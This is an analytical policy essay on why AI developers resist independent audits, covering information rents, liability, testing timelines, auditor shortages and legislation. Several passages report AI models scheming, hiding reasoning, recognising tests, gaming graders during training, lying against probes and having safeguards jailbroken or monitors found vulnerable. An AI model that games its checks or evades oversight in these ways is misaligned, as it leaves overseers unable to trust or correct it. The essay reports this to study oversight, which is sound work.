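The version the governor signed on 9 September 2026 contains no liability shield. According to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), a state agency must set up a system by January 2028 for recognising qualified "independent verification organizations", but no developer has to hire one. In a lawsuit over harm from an AI system, the fact that an audit took place under a recognised standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. The developer can therefore cite the audit as a sign of care, but the victim can still argue that the developer was careless.

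The law does not make audit findings privileged either, so a report that warned of the danger could still be used against the developer. The law does more to protect confidentiality, since the verification organisations may remove trade secrets from their annual reports to the state if they describe and justify what they remove. The new law gives little protection to a developer who fears what an audit might find, and the developer can still choose not to commission one.

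## The view that private knowledge gives developers power over the rules

Regulators who write rules for AI need to know how dangerous the models are and what each precaution would cost. Developers know far more about both, an imbalance economists call information asymmetry, so regulators have to rely largely on what developers tell them. On this view, developers resist outside examination because regulators who could check their figures would no longer have to accept them, which makes regulators the outsiders that developers most want to keep uninformed.

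### What a company gains when only it knows the cost

Suppose a regulator is choosing between two testing programmes for a developer. The full programme would prevent $20 million of harm and actually cost the developer $5 million, for a net benefit of $15 million. The light one would prevent $12 million of harm and actually cost $2 million, for a net benefit of $10 million. The full programme is therefore the better choice, but the developer claims that the programmes would cost $15 million and $4 million. On those figures, the net benefit is only $5 million for the full programme and $8 million for the light one, so the regulator orders the light one. The developer saves $3 million by exaggerating, and the public suffers $8 million more harm.

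The regulator may suspect this, but for some companies the higher figures would be true. One solution is to offer slightly more than $3 million to any developer that takes on the full programme. A company with low costs would accept because the payment covers its extra expense, while one with high costs would refuse because the full programme would cost it $11 million more than the light one. Companies would reveal their costs by accepting or refusing, but the regulator would have to pay for something she could have ordered if she had known their costs.

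An information rent is the extra money a company earns by knowing more than its regulator. In 1982, the economists David Baron and Roger Myerson studied how to regulate a monopolist whose costs the regulator cannot observe. They found that even the best scheme generally leaves extra profit with a firm whose costs are below the highest the regulator thinks possible. AI regulators seldom pay developers to comply, so a developer is more likely to get a weaker rule than extra money from its private knowledge.

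An audit of the developer's costs would eliminate the $3 million, even if the auditor worked in a locked reading room and gave the total only to the regulator. Encryption can keep the figure from competitors, but this rent depends on the government not knowing it. A developer with this motive would therefore oppose even a perfectly confidential audit.

The advantage has limits. A regulator can compare several developers, and if one admits that its costs are low, the others' claims of high costs look doubtful. Developers may also be unsure how dangerous their own models are, in which case they have less private knowledge to exploit.

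### How knowledge becomes influence

Regulatory capture occurs when an industry bends regulation to serve its own interests. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that AI is especially prone to it because the technology changes quickly, companies know more than officials, and a few firms hold most of the resources. Officials who know they lack expertise ask experts for help, and many of those experts work for the companies, so capture can occur without bribery.

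Wei, Ezell, Gabrieli and Deshpande interviewed 17 AI policy experts for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024). Fifteen said industry influenced US policy through agenda-setting, and nine said it did so by managing information. These are impressions from an earlier stage of the debate, and they do not show how much any law changed as a result. Yew and Judge (2025) go further in *Anti-Regulatory AI*, arguing that companies can use safety techniques, evaluations and even privacy-enhancing technologies to steer regulators away from binding oversight.

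A developer can influence the rules by deciding what to measure. According to Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report*, a scored record of the company's disclosures about its 2025 model o3, OpenAI's framework for severe risks tracked three categories: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself. An official worried about something else might have no comparable figure to cite. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) found that nine of 13 developers publish a list of the risks they consider, but these lists may be narrower than the ones researchers or campaigners would draw up.

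Developers also decide how much risk is acceptable. Wan and colleagues note that policymakers in the United States and the European Union have required companies to draft and publish their own risk thresholds. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group decided that o3 fell below the "High" threshold in all three categories. OpenAI's framework lets the group use "holistic judgment" as well as test scores, so an outsider who has only the scores cannot easily show that the decision was wrong.

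The law can also let a company decide what a report contains. California's SB 53 requires developers to send the state quarterly summaries of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally. But *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues, 2026) points out that the law does not specify what information about those models to disclose. A company could comply while omitting how long its models work without human supervision, which the paper describes as important for judging how large an accident could be.

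Developers also gain influence by helping governments. OpenAI gave early versions of o3 to the UK's AI Security Institute and its US counterpart, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. OpenAI and Anthropic have also let both institutes test non-public versions of their safety filters. The testers found ways around the filters, and the companies used the findings to strengthen their defenses, so the public benefited. But the institutes might lose access if they annoyed the developers, which gives them a reason to be tactful. How serious this is depends partly on whether governments can hire enough experts of their own.

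Finally, a developer can choose when officials learn what its models can do. Anthropic announced a large jump in the hacking ability of its Mythos model before releasing it. The warning was useful, but Anthropic chose the date. A company that preferred to wait could use a model internally for months while legislators debated rules based on weaker models.

Governments can also influence companies. Independent experts wrote the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which lists harmful manipulation as a systemic risk, and Google then included that risk in its own safety framework. Wan and colleagues treat this as evidence that the code changed what Google disclosed.

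### What developers withhold when no recipe is at stake

If developers only wanted to protect their methods, they should be fairly open about things that would not help anyone build a model. The 2025 index gives a rough test of this. It has 100 yes-or-no indicators, and a company earns a point for each one on which it publishes enough information. Seven companies prepared their own reports, and Wan and colleagues gathered public information on the other six. Two people independently scored each company on each indicator and agreed 89% of the time. The companies could then respond.

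The average score was about 41, down from 58 in 2024, but 55 of the indicators were new and the group of companies had changed, so the fall exaggerates any decline in openness. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney scored 14 each. The Stanford centre that runs the index has partnerships with IBM and Google, which Wan and colleagues say did not affect the results.

The index does not separate trade secrets from other information, but one can group its topic scores to do so approximately.

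| Information | Indicators | Average for 13 companies | Anthropic | Google | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training data, computing power and model design | 30 | 28% | 4 points | 5 points | 1 point |
| Usage and economic impact | 12 | 27% | 5 points | 2 points | 2 points |
| Monitoring after release, including incident reporting | 7 | 43% | 4 points | 3 points | 5 points |

As a group, the 13 companies disclose as little about how people use their models as about how to build them. This doesn't fit well with the view that companies disclose little because they want to keep their methods secret. The three leading developers fit that view better, because they disclosed more where a rival had less to learn. Together they earned 11% of the available points on the first row, 25% on the second and 57% on the third.

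Some of the information in the middle row is commercially sensitive, however. It includes the names of a developer's five largest business customers, which a rival's sales team could use. Individual indicators provide a clearer test. To earn the point on misuse, a company must explain how to report an incident, how quickly it will respond and when it will publish the results. OpenAI published a similar procedure for security incidents, but its entry for misuse reads "Not disclosed" and gives no reason. OpenAI also gave no figures for usage by country.

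OpenAI named several outside organisations that tested o3, but it did not disclose the terms of their work or any payments. Those terms could show whether the company controlled what the evaluators published, which a regulator would want to know before relying on their findings. The terms probably would not help a competitor build a better model.

Developers are also much more willing to publish test results about ability than about risk. Twelve of the 13 published results on what their models can do, but only four evaluated the risks before release and published the results at launch. Neither kind of result reveals how to build a model, but high ability scores attract customers, and Wan and colleagues suggest that risk results could encourage lawsuits. The difference therefore supports the view that developers fear liability at least as strongly as it supports the view that they want power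 over the rules.

A more basic limitation is that the index measures what companies tell the public, so a developer could score badly and still give regulators everything they ask for in confidence. Withholding information from the public still helps a developer influence the rules, because researchers and journalists cannot correct a misleading account without their own figures.

### Innocent reasons for saying little

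Some of the information is probably missing because nobody compiled it, which takes work. Developers had four weeks to answer the 100 questions, with up to two more on request, and one company that declined to take part said its team was too busy. Companies that prepared their own reports scored about twice as high as those that did not. The gap was much smaller, 4.6 points against 3.5, on six items that anyone could check, such as whether the company publishes a change log. The higher overall scores may therefore not be due only to greater openness.

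Customer demand also affects how much developers disclose. Companies that sell mainly to other businesses scored more than twice as high as those that serve both businesses and consumers. Business customers take on some of the risk when they build a product on a model, so they have reason to ask about it. Ordinary users rarely ask where the training data came from. A developer may therefore disclose little because few of its customers would notice, without giving any thought to regulators.

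Google argues that competitors could combine facts that are harmless separately. It declined to state how much computing power it used because a rival could combine that figure with the model's architecture and a summary of its training data to work out more of Google's approach. This argument is plausible for the first row of the table. IBM did disclose everything in that row, but it estimated the cost of its model at only $10 million, so it had much less to lose than a company spending hundreds of millions. The argument is weak for a misuse-reporting procedure, which would add almost nothing to what a rival knows about the model.

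Anthropic gave a single reason for withholding information on 27 of the 100 indicators. It said the information was proprietary and that withholding it protected the company's competitive advantages and intellectual property. This may be true of most of the 27, but an outsider can't tell which ones from a blanket answer.

Some developers have supported binding rules, which also counts against this view. OpenAI and Anthropic backed the Illinois bill on annual audits, and *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that technology companies have rarely lobbied for rules that would shut out competitors. It adds that large firms have often turned existing rules to their advantage, and that teachers, doctors, lawyers and media companies would also lobby an AI regulator. But a developer can ask for regulation and still want to shape it. The developer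 in the example above could sincerely support a testing law and still collect its $3 million by supplying the cost estimates. Supporting a law that lets auditors check those estimates would be much better evidence of good faith.

### Telling deliberate withholding from neglect

If gaps in companies' answers come from neglect, companies should fill some of them when asked. After Wan and colleagues sent out provisional scores, companies clarified or corrected their answers on 19 indicators on average, and scores rose by almost ten points. Many of the original gaps were evidently oversights or misunderstandings. Neglect is a less plausible explanation for the gaps that remained, since the companies that prepared their own reports had a model answer for every question. Even those gaps do not necessarily show that companies withheld information, because a company with no procedure for misuse reports,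 for example, would have had nothing to withhold.

A company that stops publishing something has more clearly made a choice. In 2024 OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as the provider of its computing power, and in 2025 it left the answer blank. Repeating the answer would have taken almost no effort, so the omission was probably deliberate, but that doesn't show why OpenAI made it. OpenAI might have been thinking of its commercial relationships, and not knowing which data centre the company used could hardly have misled a regulator about the cost of a safety rule.

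Showing that a developer withheld information for leverage would require evidence of its reasons. The best evidence would be internal messages revealing that managers held back a figure until officials had settled a rule. A large difference between the compliance costs a company gave to legislators and those it gave to investors would also be suspicious. So would a habit of publishing reassuring results during a government consultation and worrying ones just after it closed.

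A regulator could also run a simple test by asking a developer in confidence for one rounded figure, such as the share of changes to its training code that a human expert reviews, and offering to help compile it. That would deal with most of the objections about staff time and competitors, but the developer could still have reasons to refuse. Charnock and colleagues, who recommend giving regulators sensitive details about internal models privately, concede that officials may still find a company's practices concerning. A developer that refused even on these terms would probably be worried about how the regulator would use the figure, although it might also fear that the figure would end up in court.

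## The view that release schedules leave no time for outside testing

A developer with no secrets to protect may still turn outside testers away because it wants to release its model soon. Tests before release usually need the final version of a model or something close to it, so they delay the launch. Apollo Research's *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026) calls this delay the biggest practical objection to such tests. On this view, developers would accept much more oversight if it never delayed a product. Better encryption would do little to help, because a test takes at least as long inside a secure enclave as outside one.

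### What a three-week test costs

GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, led the Epoch Capabilities Index for 352 days. The research group Epoch AI publishes the index, which combines results from more than 50 benchmarks. From February 2024 to June 2026, 17 models took the lead in turn, and their median time at the top was about seven weeks.

Suppose a developer expects its new model to lead for seven weeks before a rival releases a better one. If an outside test delays the launch by three weeks and the rival doesn't wait, the developer loses about 43% of its time in the lead. The same delay would have used up only 6% of GPT-4's lead. If the developer had to wait for a moderate-assurance audit, which Brundage and colleagues expect to take months, the delay could outlast the seven-week lead.

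The 43% figure probably exaggerates the commercial loss. Epoch AI tracks the lead by model rather than by developer, and developers often overtake their own models. OpenAI's o1-mini led for 96 days until o1 replaced it and led for another 98. A three-week test would have taken 11% of the company's lead, which lasted at least 194 days. A model also continues to earn money after it loses the lead. Some of the 17 changes rest on differences in score that are smaller than the margin of error.

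### Why both developers skip a test that both would accept

Suppose two developers finish equally good models on the same day. Each expects to earn $200 million from its model, after allowing for the cost of accidents. A three-week test would cost a developer $30 million in sales while it waits. If the other developer launches immediately, it also takes $60 million of the waiting developer's sales. But the test saves the developer that runs it $50 million on average, by catching faults before they cause expensive accidents. One developer's earnings then depend on both choices:

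| | Rival tests | Rival skips the test |
|---|---|---|
| Developer tests | $220 million | $160 million |
| Developer skips the test | $260 million | $200 million |

Whatever the rival does, the developer earns $40 million more by skipping the test. The rival faces the same choice, so both skip it and earn $200 million each, although each would have earned $220 million if both had tested. This is a prisoner's dilemma.

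A law that made both developers test would remove the $60 million loss, because neither could take the other's customers by launching early. A market leader would still get its seven weeks at the top, since its rival would also have to wait three weeks. But each developer would still lose $30 million in sales during the delay. If the test saved each only $20 million, each would earn $190 million under the law and would be better off without it. The public might still gain, since people outside the company bear much of the harm from an accident. Even a developer that wants a binding rule may therefore lobby for a short test.

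Developers might also keep testing without a law, because they compete again with every new model. A developer that skips a test while its rival runs one gains $40 million. If the rival responds by never testing again, both earn $20 million less on each later release, so the first developer loses its gain after two more releases. But the rival can only respond if it notices the skipped test, and it can't easily see whether a company tested for three weeks or three days.

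Developers in other countries might ignore the law. Alibaba's Qwen3.7-Max, released in May 2026, scored slightly lower on Epoch AI's index than Gemini 3 Pro, which Google had released six months earlier. By that measure, a three-week wait would use up about an eighth of Google's head start over Alibaba. Foreign competition is therefore a better argument against a test that lasts months than against a three-week wait.

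### How long testers have had

OpenAI's safety staff squeezed their tests of GPT-4o for catastrophic risks into one week to meet the May 2024 launch date that the company's leaders had set, according to a Washington Post report. OpenAI had invited employees to a launch party before the tests began. One of the Post's three anonymous sources said, "We basically failed at the process." OpenAI had a competitive reason to hurry, because Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus had overtaken GPT-4 on Epoch's index about ten weeks before the launch.

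OpenAI replied that it "didn't cut corners" and promised to allow more time in future. A member of the testing team said that a week had been enough, but admitted that the schedule was tight. The team had rehearsed the tests and agreed with senior executives that if the results were alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version that the team had already tested. This was a sensible way to reduce the pressure, because a bad result might have meant a weaker product but would not have delayed the launch.

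The one-week limit applied to OpenAI's own tests for catastrophic risk, and some outside testers had longer. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* describes more than 100 external red teamers (people who try to make a model misbehave) who tested successive versions from early March to late June. They started about two months before the launch, but on unfinished versions.

A year later the complaints were more serious. The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* cites a Financial Times report that GPT-4 was tested for six months, while testers had only days for o3. The complaints came from eight OpenAI staff or outside testers, according to TechBriefly's *OpenAI speeds AI testing, sparks safety concerns* (2025). Sources told the Financial Times that OpenAI wanted to keep pace with Meta, Google and xAI. Windows Central's *OpenAI is reportedly prioritizing shiny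 products over safety processes again* quotes a person familiar with the testing of o3 as saying that "because there is more demand for it, they want it out faster."

Johannes Heidecke, who leads OpenAI's safety systems, answered that the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness. OpenAI also said automation had made its tests more efficient. Testing a checkpoint before the model is finished can also save time. A former technical employee called this bad practice because the public gets a different version, but OpenAI said the checkpoints it tested were almost identical to the final models.

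OpenAI gave a less alarming account of o3 in a survey by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from AI, saying that at least one outside evaluator had continuous access for more than two weeks before release. Other testers may still have had only days. OpenAI allowed evaluators more queries than ordinary customers but still set a limit, which can make a short testing period even less useful. The Chinese developer Zhipu reported more than three weeks of access with no such limit, while xAI said it had not commissioned any outside tests. These answers are self-reported and cover one model per company, but they suggest that a company has some choice about how much time to allow, even in a competitive market.

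OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) says that evaluators of GPT-5 received early checkpoints and some of the company's own test results. Some could also read the model's reasoning or use versions with fewer safeguards. But the post doesn't say how long the testing lasted, so readers can't tell whether the testers had enough time. For gpt-oss, a model whose weights it published in August 2025, OpenAI ran the most expensive experiments itself and asked outsiders to review its methods over several weeks. The reviewers didn't have to repeat the work, but they had to rely more on what OpenAI showed them.

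### Government testing before release

In May 2026 Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation test their models before release. OpenAI and Anthropic renegotiated similar agreements from 2024, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. The centre had already completed more than 40 assessments, including some of unreleased models. The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models* reports that developers also supply versions with weaker safeguards and that the new agreements allow testing in classified environments. Microsoft's Natasha Crampton welcomed the centre's expertise as a complement to the company's own tests, according to NewsGhana's *US Government to Test Google, Microsoft and xAI Models Before Launch*.

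These agreements partly solve the prisoner's dilemma. A developer has less to lose from waiting if its main rivals wait too, and a tester that deals with all five companies can notice which of them allows too little time. But the agreements are voluntary, so a company in a hurry could still give the centre only a few days for testing.

In May, the Trump administration was considering a mandatory review that could have bound every developer. In August, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the White House had finalised a voluntary framework for testing what models can do in cyberattacks. The framework was still secret in September (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, 2026), so outsiders could not check whether it gave testers a minimum amount of time.

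The centre may also have become less independent. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported in November that staff at the centre, by then called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, were informally answering to a White House office. If the White House wanted American models on the market quickly, it could press the testers to finish early.

### Oversight that delays nothing

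If time is the main obstacle, developers should be willing to accept outside oversight that doesn't delay a launch. In July 2026 Apollo Research proposed that outsiders assess training runs while they are still under way. Apollo intends to do this work itself, so it has a stake in the proposal.

Apollo is mainly concerned about scheming, in which a model secretly pursues goals its developer did not intend and hides this from the developer. A model might show signs of scheming halfway through training and later learn to conceal them, in which case a test of the finished model could miss the problem. Apollo is very uncertain about this but thinks it likely enough to justify looking earlier. It proposes three tiers of access:

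- **Checkpoint evaluations.** The developer can run the assessor's fixed set of tests on its checkpoints and return the results, or it can let the assessor question them directly and follow up anything odd.
- **Data inspections.** The assessor examines the examples, practice tasks and reward signals used in training, along with the model's attempts at the tasks. These can show whether training actually rewarded bad behaviour.
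- **Process reviews.** The developer shares a record of what went wrong during training and how it responded. For example, staff might notice alarming reasoning and train the model on nicer-looking reasoning. If they do this often enough, the model may learn to hide its reasoning from them.

Apollo expects no delay to releases, because the assessors would work in parallel with training. Developers already do some of this work themselves. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* describes how Anthropic monitors its training runs, and quotes the company's admission that the checks "did not catch every problematic environment in time". An outside assessor could start from the records of this kind of monitoring.

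A developer that refused such an assessment might still be worried about time. Its staff would have to answer the assessor's questions, and Apollo Research says the relevant people are already rushed. A serious finding could also force the developer to repeat part of the training. Or the developer might refuse because of secrecy, since Apollo counts the information involved among the most sensitive intellectual property in the world. Apollo would keep bulk data on the developer's own machines and limit how much could leave them, but it mostly relies on non-disclosure agreements to protect a training method that fits in a few sentences.

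Apollo also suggests starting with an old training run, which would better test the developers' motives. No launch would depend on the result, and the methods would be less valuable to a rival. A developer that refused this too would probably be short of staff or worried about what the assessor might find.

There is some evidence that OpenAI will allow this kind of access. MINT Research reports that Apollo tested checkpoints from a training run of o3 that was more than a year old by then. In one scenario about breaking a promise, a late checkpoint did what its grader would reward rather than what the developer wanted 87% of the time, compared with 40% for an earlier one. OpenAI let outsiders study a worrying change that had occurred during training when no release was at stake, as the time explanation predicts.

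The review of OpenAI's Hugging Face breach fits this explanation less well. Three outside researchers spent six days at OpenAI, but the scope they had agreed with the company excluded how the agents' behaviour arose during training. The incident had already happened, so a launch date is not an obvious reason for the exclusion. Six days may have been too short to study a training run as well. OpenAI published its own finding that cheating had increased during a run that contributed to the model responsible, and an adviser to California's emergency services office called for a third party to examine it.

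OpenAI's and Anthropic's support for the Illinois bill is easier to explain if their concern is time, because an annual audit need not delay any particular release. But that concern can't explain why both companies reportedly sought control over what evaluators publish. A developer worried only about its launch date could let evaluators publish their findings a month after launch.

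## The view that there are too few capable auditors

Few people know how to examine an advanced model. Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* reports that METR's most immediate concern is that the number of people who can do this independently is growing too slowly. If the shortage is severe, most audits would be done poorly or not at all, even if developers gave outsiders all the access and time they wanted.

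But besides skilled staff, auditors need money for computing power, methods they can trust and the ability to insist on answers, and some of these are much scarcer than others.

### People and money

Money is becoming less of a problem, at least for the best-known evaluator. METR raised commitments of around $71 million in six months, according to an August 2026 entry in METR's *Updates*. CNBC (2026) reported the same figure and compared it with METR's 2024 contributions of $13.6 million. The two figures are not quite comparable, because donors may spread a commitment over several years. METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024) announced about $17 million from one group of donors, more than METR's total contributions for that year.

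METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) said the organization's three main lines of work could each use about $5 million in 2026, or about $15 million in total. METR has since raised nearly five times that amount.

Beth Barnes, who runs METR, told Business Insider that it was struggling to hire enough researchers despite its fundraising. CNBC put its full-time staff at fewer than 50. Barnes had already written in *elizabethbarnes's quick takes* that hiring was difficult because METR needs people who might otherwise work for AI developers, whose pay offers were soaring.

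There are few such people to hire. According to Mint's *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?*, Glass.ai, a business intelligence firm, searched LinkedIn and other public sources for full-time safety staff at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, and found 373 among more than 11,000 employees. Three of the companies said the estimates were too low but gave no figures of their own, and xAI did not respond. If the count is roughly right, an evaluator that hired 40 of these people would increase independent checking but reduce internal checking, because it would take more than a tenth of the four companies' safety staff.

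Overseers also draw on the same few experts. METR has a contract to advise the European AI Office on the risk of losing control of AI, and METR's *Featured Research* lists the UK's AI Security Institute as a partner. Anthropic has given six METR researchers roughly the access of its own employees, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. If four more developers made the same offer, METR would need 30 people for this work alone, more than half its staff.

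Some evaluators are growing quickly. Vals AI, which tests how well models do industry-specific tasks, went from eight employees to about 30 in 2026 and raised $40 million. But people who can write a good test of accounting skills can't necessarily detect hidden goals in a model.

Better software would let each auditor do more. FAR.AI's *AViD Workshop 2026*, a summary of a meeting on verifying AI development, suggests that new tools could give evaluators deeper access and make their analysis faster and more automated. Privacy technology might therefore ease the shortage of auditors a little, but skilled people would still have to choose the tests and interpret the results.

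### Computing power and security

Tests of AI agents can be expensive, because an agent may work for hours on one task and the evaluator has to repeat each task many times. If each attempt cost $50 in computing power, running 200 tasks 20 times each would cost $200,000, and the evaluator would have to pay again for the next version of the model.

Developers often cover this cost by letting evaluators use their models for free. METR takes no payment from AI companies but accepts what it calls "significant free tokens" (the units of text by which companies charge for use). The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), which Miles Brundage leads, refuses cash from frontier developers and their executives but accepts credits from six technology companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, as MINT Research reports. METR has acknowledged that free use gives it a reason to stay on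 cordial terms with the companies, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). Free use also lets the developer help decide how much testing an outsider can afford.

Evaluators have to protect what they learn. METR (2026) disclosed that in March attackers stole a key for using public models, and that attackers later probed its systems. After an investigation with its security consultants, METR believes the attackers reached nothing sensitive. A new group would need similar protection before a developer could sensibly trust it with secrets, and providing that protection takes money and specialists away from testing.

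### The weak science of evaluation

Suppose an auditor runs a model 1,000 times and never sees it sabotage a task. She can be 95% confident that it does so in less than about 0.3% of runs, because at that rate the chance of 1,000 clean runs would be about 5% (0.997^1000). If customers run the model a million times a day, there could still be up to about 3,000 acts of sabotage daily. With the budget for 10,000 runs, she could lower that limit to about 300.

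But this calculation holds only if the model behaves the same way in tests as it does for customers, and more runs can't establish that. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies the loss of control over AI, told NPR that it is very difficult to learn much from a test about behaviour outside the tested setting. Models also increasingly detect when they are being tested. Dan Selsam, an OpenAI researcher, has warned that developers are losing the ability to see how models act when they believe nobody is watching. Mallen still thinks the results have some value, and says there is fairly strong evidence that current systems do not cheat on tasks in pursuit of a long-term goal.

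Goyal and colleagues trained simulated auditors, which they call probes, and tested each one on cases left out of its training. The results also show how far an auditor's methods limit what she can do with access. "Compute" in the paper's title means the size of the probe, so the results don't measure the cost of running a large model.

Deeper access reduced the average error in estimates of unfairness by only 0.01 to 0.03, while a larger probe reduced it by 0.02 to 0.10. The gain from deeper access was small because unfairness here is the difference between two averages of the model's outputs, and any customer can see those outputs.

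For the other two tasks, Goyal and colleagues report the probability that a probe rates a randomly chosen bad response as more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest one. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance. When a developer swapped one response for another, probes given only the model's final predictions scored about 0.5, regardless of their size or number of queries.

The most important results for real audits were on lie detection. The probes were trained on conversations in which a language model had been told either to lie or to be truthful.

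| What the probe had | Average score |
|---|---|
| 100 conversations, no view of the internals | About 0.73 |
| 3,000 conversations, no view of the internals | 0.90 |
| 100 conversations, one internal layer | 0.92 |
| 3,000 conversations, one internal layer | 0.98 |
| The most conversations and access, with unfamiliar kinds of lie | 0.67 |

The first four rows support auditors who ask for access, since access to a single layer helped more than 2,900 extra conversations did. The last row supports people who doubt that auditors could use that access, because the best-equipped probes did much worse when the models lied for reasons not in the training examples. On one kind of lie, in which a model under pressure gives a different answer from its usual one, probes for two of the models did no better than chance. Extra training conversations generally made the probes slightly worse at detecting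 unfamiliar lies, perhaps because the probes had learned to spot signs of the instruction to lie.

An auditor with a large budget and full access to a commercial model could therefore still miss important lies, because nobody can give her labelled examples of a kind of deception that nobody has caught yet. Goyal and colleagues point out that better methods might achieve more with the same resources, so their scores are a minimum. A human auditor would also use other evidence, such as training records.

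### Authority to insist on an answer

Skilled staff were not enough when the UK's AI Security Institute tested the safeguards on OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Its experts needed six hours to find a universal jailbreak, a method of getting round the model's refusals. OpenAI said it had fixed the weakness, but the institute could not properly test the final version, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026). OpenAI, which has no duty to act on the institute's findings, released the model. Attestation could have shown which version was running, but the institute would still have needed to test whether the fix worked.

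Private evaluators have even less power. SecureBio, a non-profit that tests what models know about biology, agreed to examine OpenAI's Astra model in five working days but got only four. According to a standard that several evaluators have adopted, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20, so SecureBio narrowed its work. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power" and that only a legal requirement for outside evaluations would change this. Even after the Hugging Face breach, the outside investigators could not query the main model involved.

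These auditors produced less than they could have because the companies controlled the terms. Anyone who sees only a short report might conclude that the auditors lacked skill.

### How auditors learn without access

Auditors learn to do the job well largely by doing it, and that requires access. A developer can reasonably turn away a team that has never handled sensitive material, but the team then stays inexperienced, and the next developer has the same reason to refuse.

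METR took about three and a half years to earn employee-level access for its researchers at Anthropic after publishing its first tests of GPT-4 and Claude in March 2023. UA.News, relaying a TechCrunch report, describes three levels of outside assessment at Anthropic, with METR alone at the top. SecureBio, at the bottom, does narrow reviews and needs Anthropic's permission to publish. The ranking may reflect real differences in skill and security, but Anthropic decides who moves up.

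Auditors can learn some of the work without a developer's permission. Anyone can download an open-weight model and study its internals, as Goyal and colleagues did. METR has tested models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba without the companies' involvement. But auditors can't use these models to practise reading a developer's incident logs or interviewing its staff, and a moderate-assurance audit requires both. Apollo Research's proposal to start with old training runs would help, because a beginner's mistake would not delay a launch.

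Weak methods can also be a reason to give auditors more access. According to againstmoloch's *AI Radar #28*, Apollo Research and AVERI argue that some evaluators need deeper access because models have become so good at recognising tests. They ask for, among other things, the model's unedited reasoning, which might mention the possibility of a test.

Skilled outsiders have already used deep access to find flaws in AI developers' systems. A single METR employee spent three weeks attacking the systems that Anthropic uses to monitor its AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities. In October 2026 METR reported similar results at OpenAI, where a METR employee worked with one from Redwood Research.

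METR also used deep access to study how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. It concluded that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, and someone who looked only at public models could have argued that there was hardly any. The access changed the evaluators' minds, although Anthropic redacted some of the important findings.

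The claim that full access would achieve little is too strong. The shortage of capable auditors limits how many audits can take place at once and how much confidence they deserve, but it doesn't justify refusing a team that is ready to start.

### Ways to get more auditors

California's AB 1405, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2026, creates a state registry of AI auditors. Anthropic backed the bill in August, and OpenAI endorsed it the day Newsom signed it. A registry makes auditors easier to find, but it doesn't train any. If it is easy to join, it could also make inexperienced firms look better qualified than they are.

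Large consultancies could supply staff much faster, since they already employ many thousands of people and know how to work inside other companies. But they often have other business with the companies they would assess. Anthropic is paying Accenture for embedded evaluation, for example, and their relationship also includes promoting Anthropic's tools to businesses. A consultancy in this position could lose that other business as well as its audit fee if it wrote a harsh report. Its staff may also know very little about how a model might deceive them, even if they know a great deal about corporate controls.

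A pooled fund would make auditors' income less dependent on any one developer. Anthropic says that money for independent evaluation should eventually come from pooled or government sources, and Brundage has also raised the idea of pooled industry funding. If a developer with $10 billion in annual revenue contributed just 0.1% of it, that would provide $10 million, enough for up to ten moderate-assurance audits at the lowest price that Brundage and colleagues suggest. But if the developers controlled the fund, they could still cut it when they disliked the findings. In the short run, much of the money might only raise the pay of people who already do this work.

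Governments could pay for auditors out of taxes and give them legal powers that no private fund could offer. A draft federal bill would set aside $300 million for the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation to test frontier models, according to the commentator Joebot's blog, *AI Confidential*. That is more than four times what METR raised, but it is only a proposal, and the centre would have to recruit from the same small pool of candidates. Officials would also need the power to demand a model's final version and enough time to test it, or they could end up in the same position as the UK institute with GPT-5.5.

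## How the explanations can be told apart

When a developer refuses an audit and cites confidentiality, its statement is weak evidence of its real reason, because it would probably say the same thing under any of the five explanations. Most people accept that a company may protect its inventions, and outsiders can't easily check the claim without seeing the secret. The other explanations sound worse, and a company that admitted to fearing lawsuits would give future plaintiffs a statement to use against it.

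It is more informative to watch what developers do when one of the possible obstacles to oversight changes, such as the risk of exposing their secrets. Accounting researchers have used this kind of test on an older dispute over companies' claim to investors that publishing more would help competitors.

### When companies say that disclosure would help their rivals

In the 1990s the body that sets US accounting standards proposed that companies report their results in more detail for each part of the business. Many firms lobbied against the rule as "competitively harmful to the reporting enterprise", but their real motive was unclear, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Do Companies Lobby Against Mandatory Disclosure to Protect Proprietary Information?* (2022). If managers wanted to hide a badly run division from shareholders, the rule should have helped the companies by exposing the problem.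 But *Proprietary Costs and Corporate Lobbying Against Changes in Mandatory Disclosure* found that the operating performance of these firms fell once the rule took effect, which suggests that their concern about competitive harm was sincere. The fall is not conclusive, since firms that already expected a few bad years may have lobbied harder.

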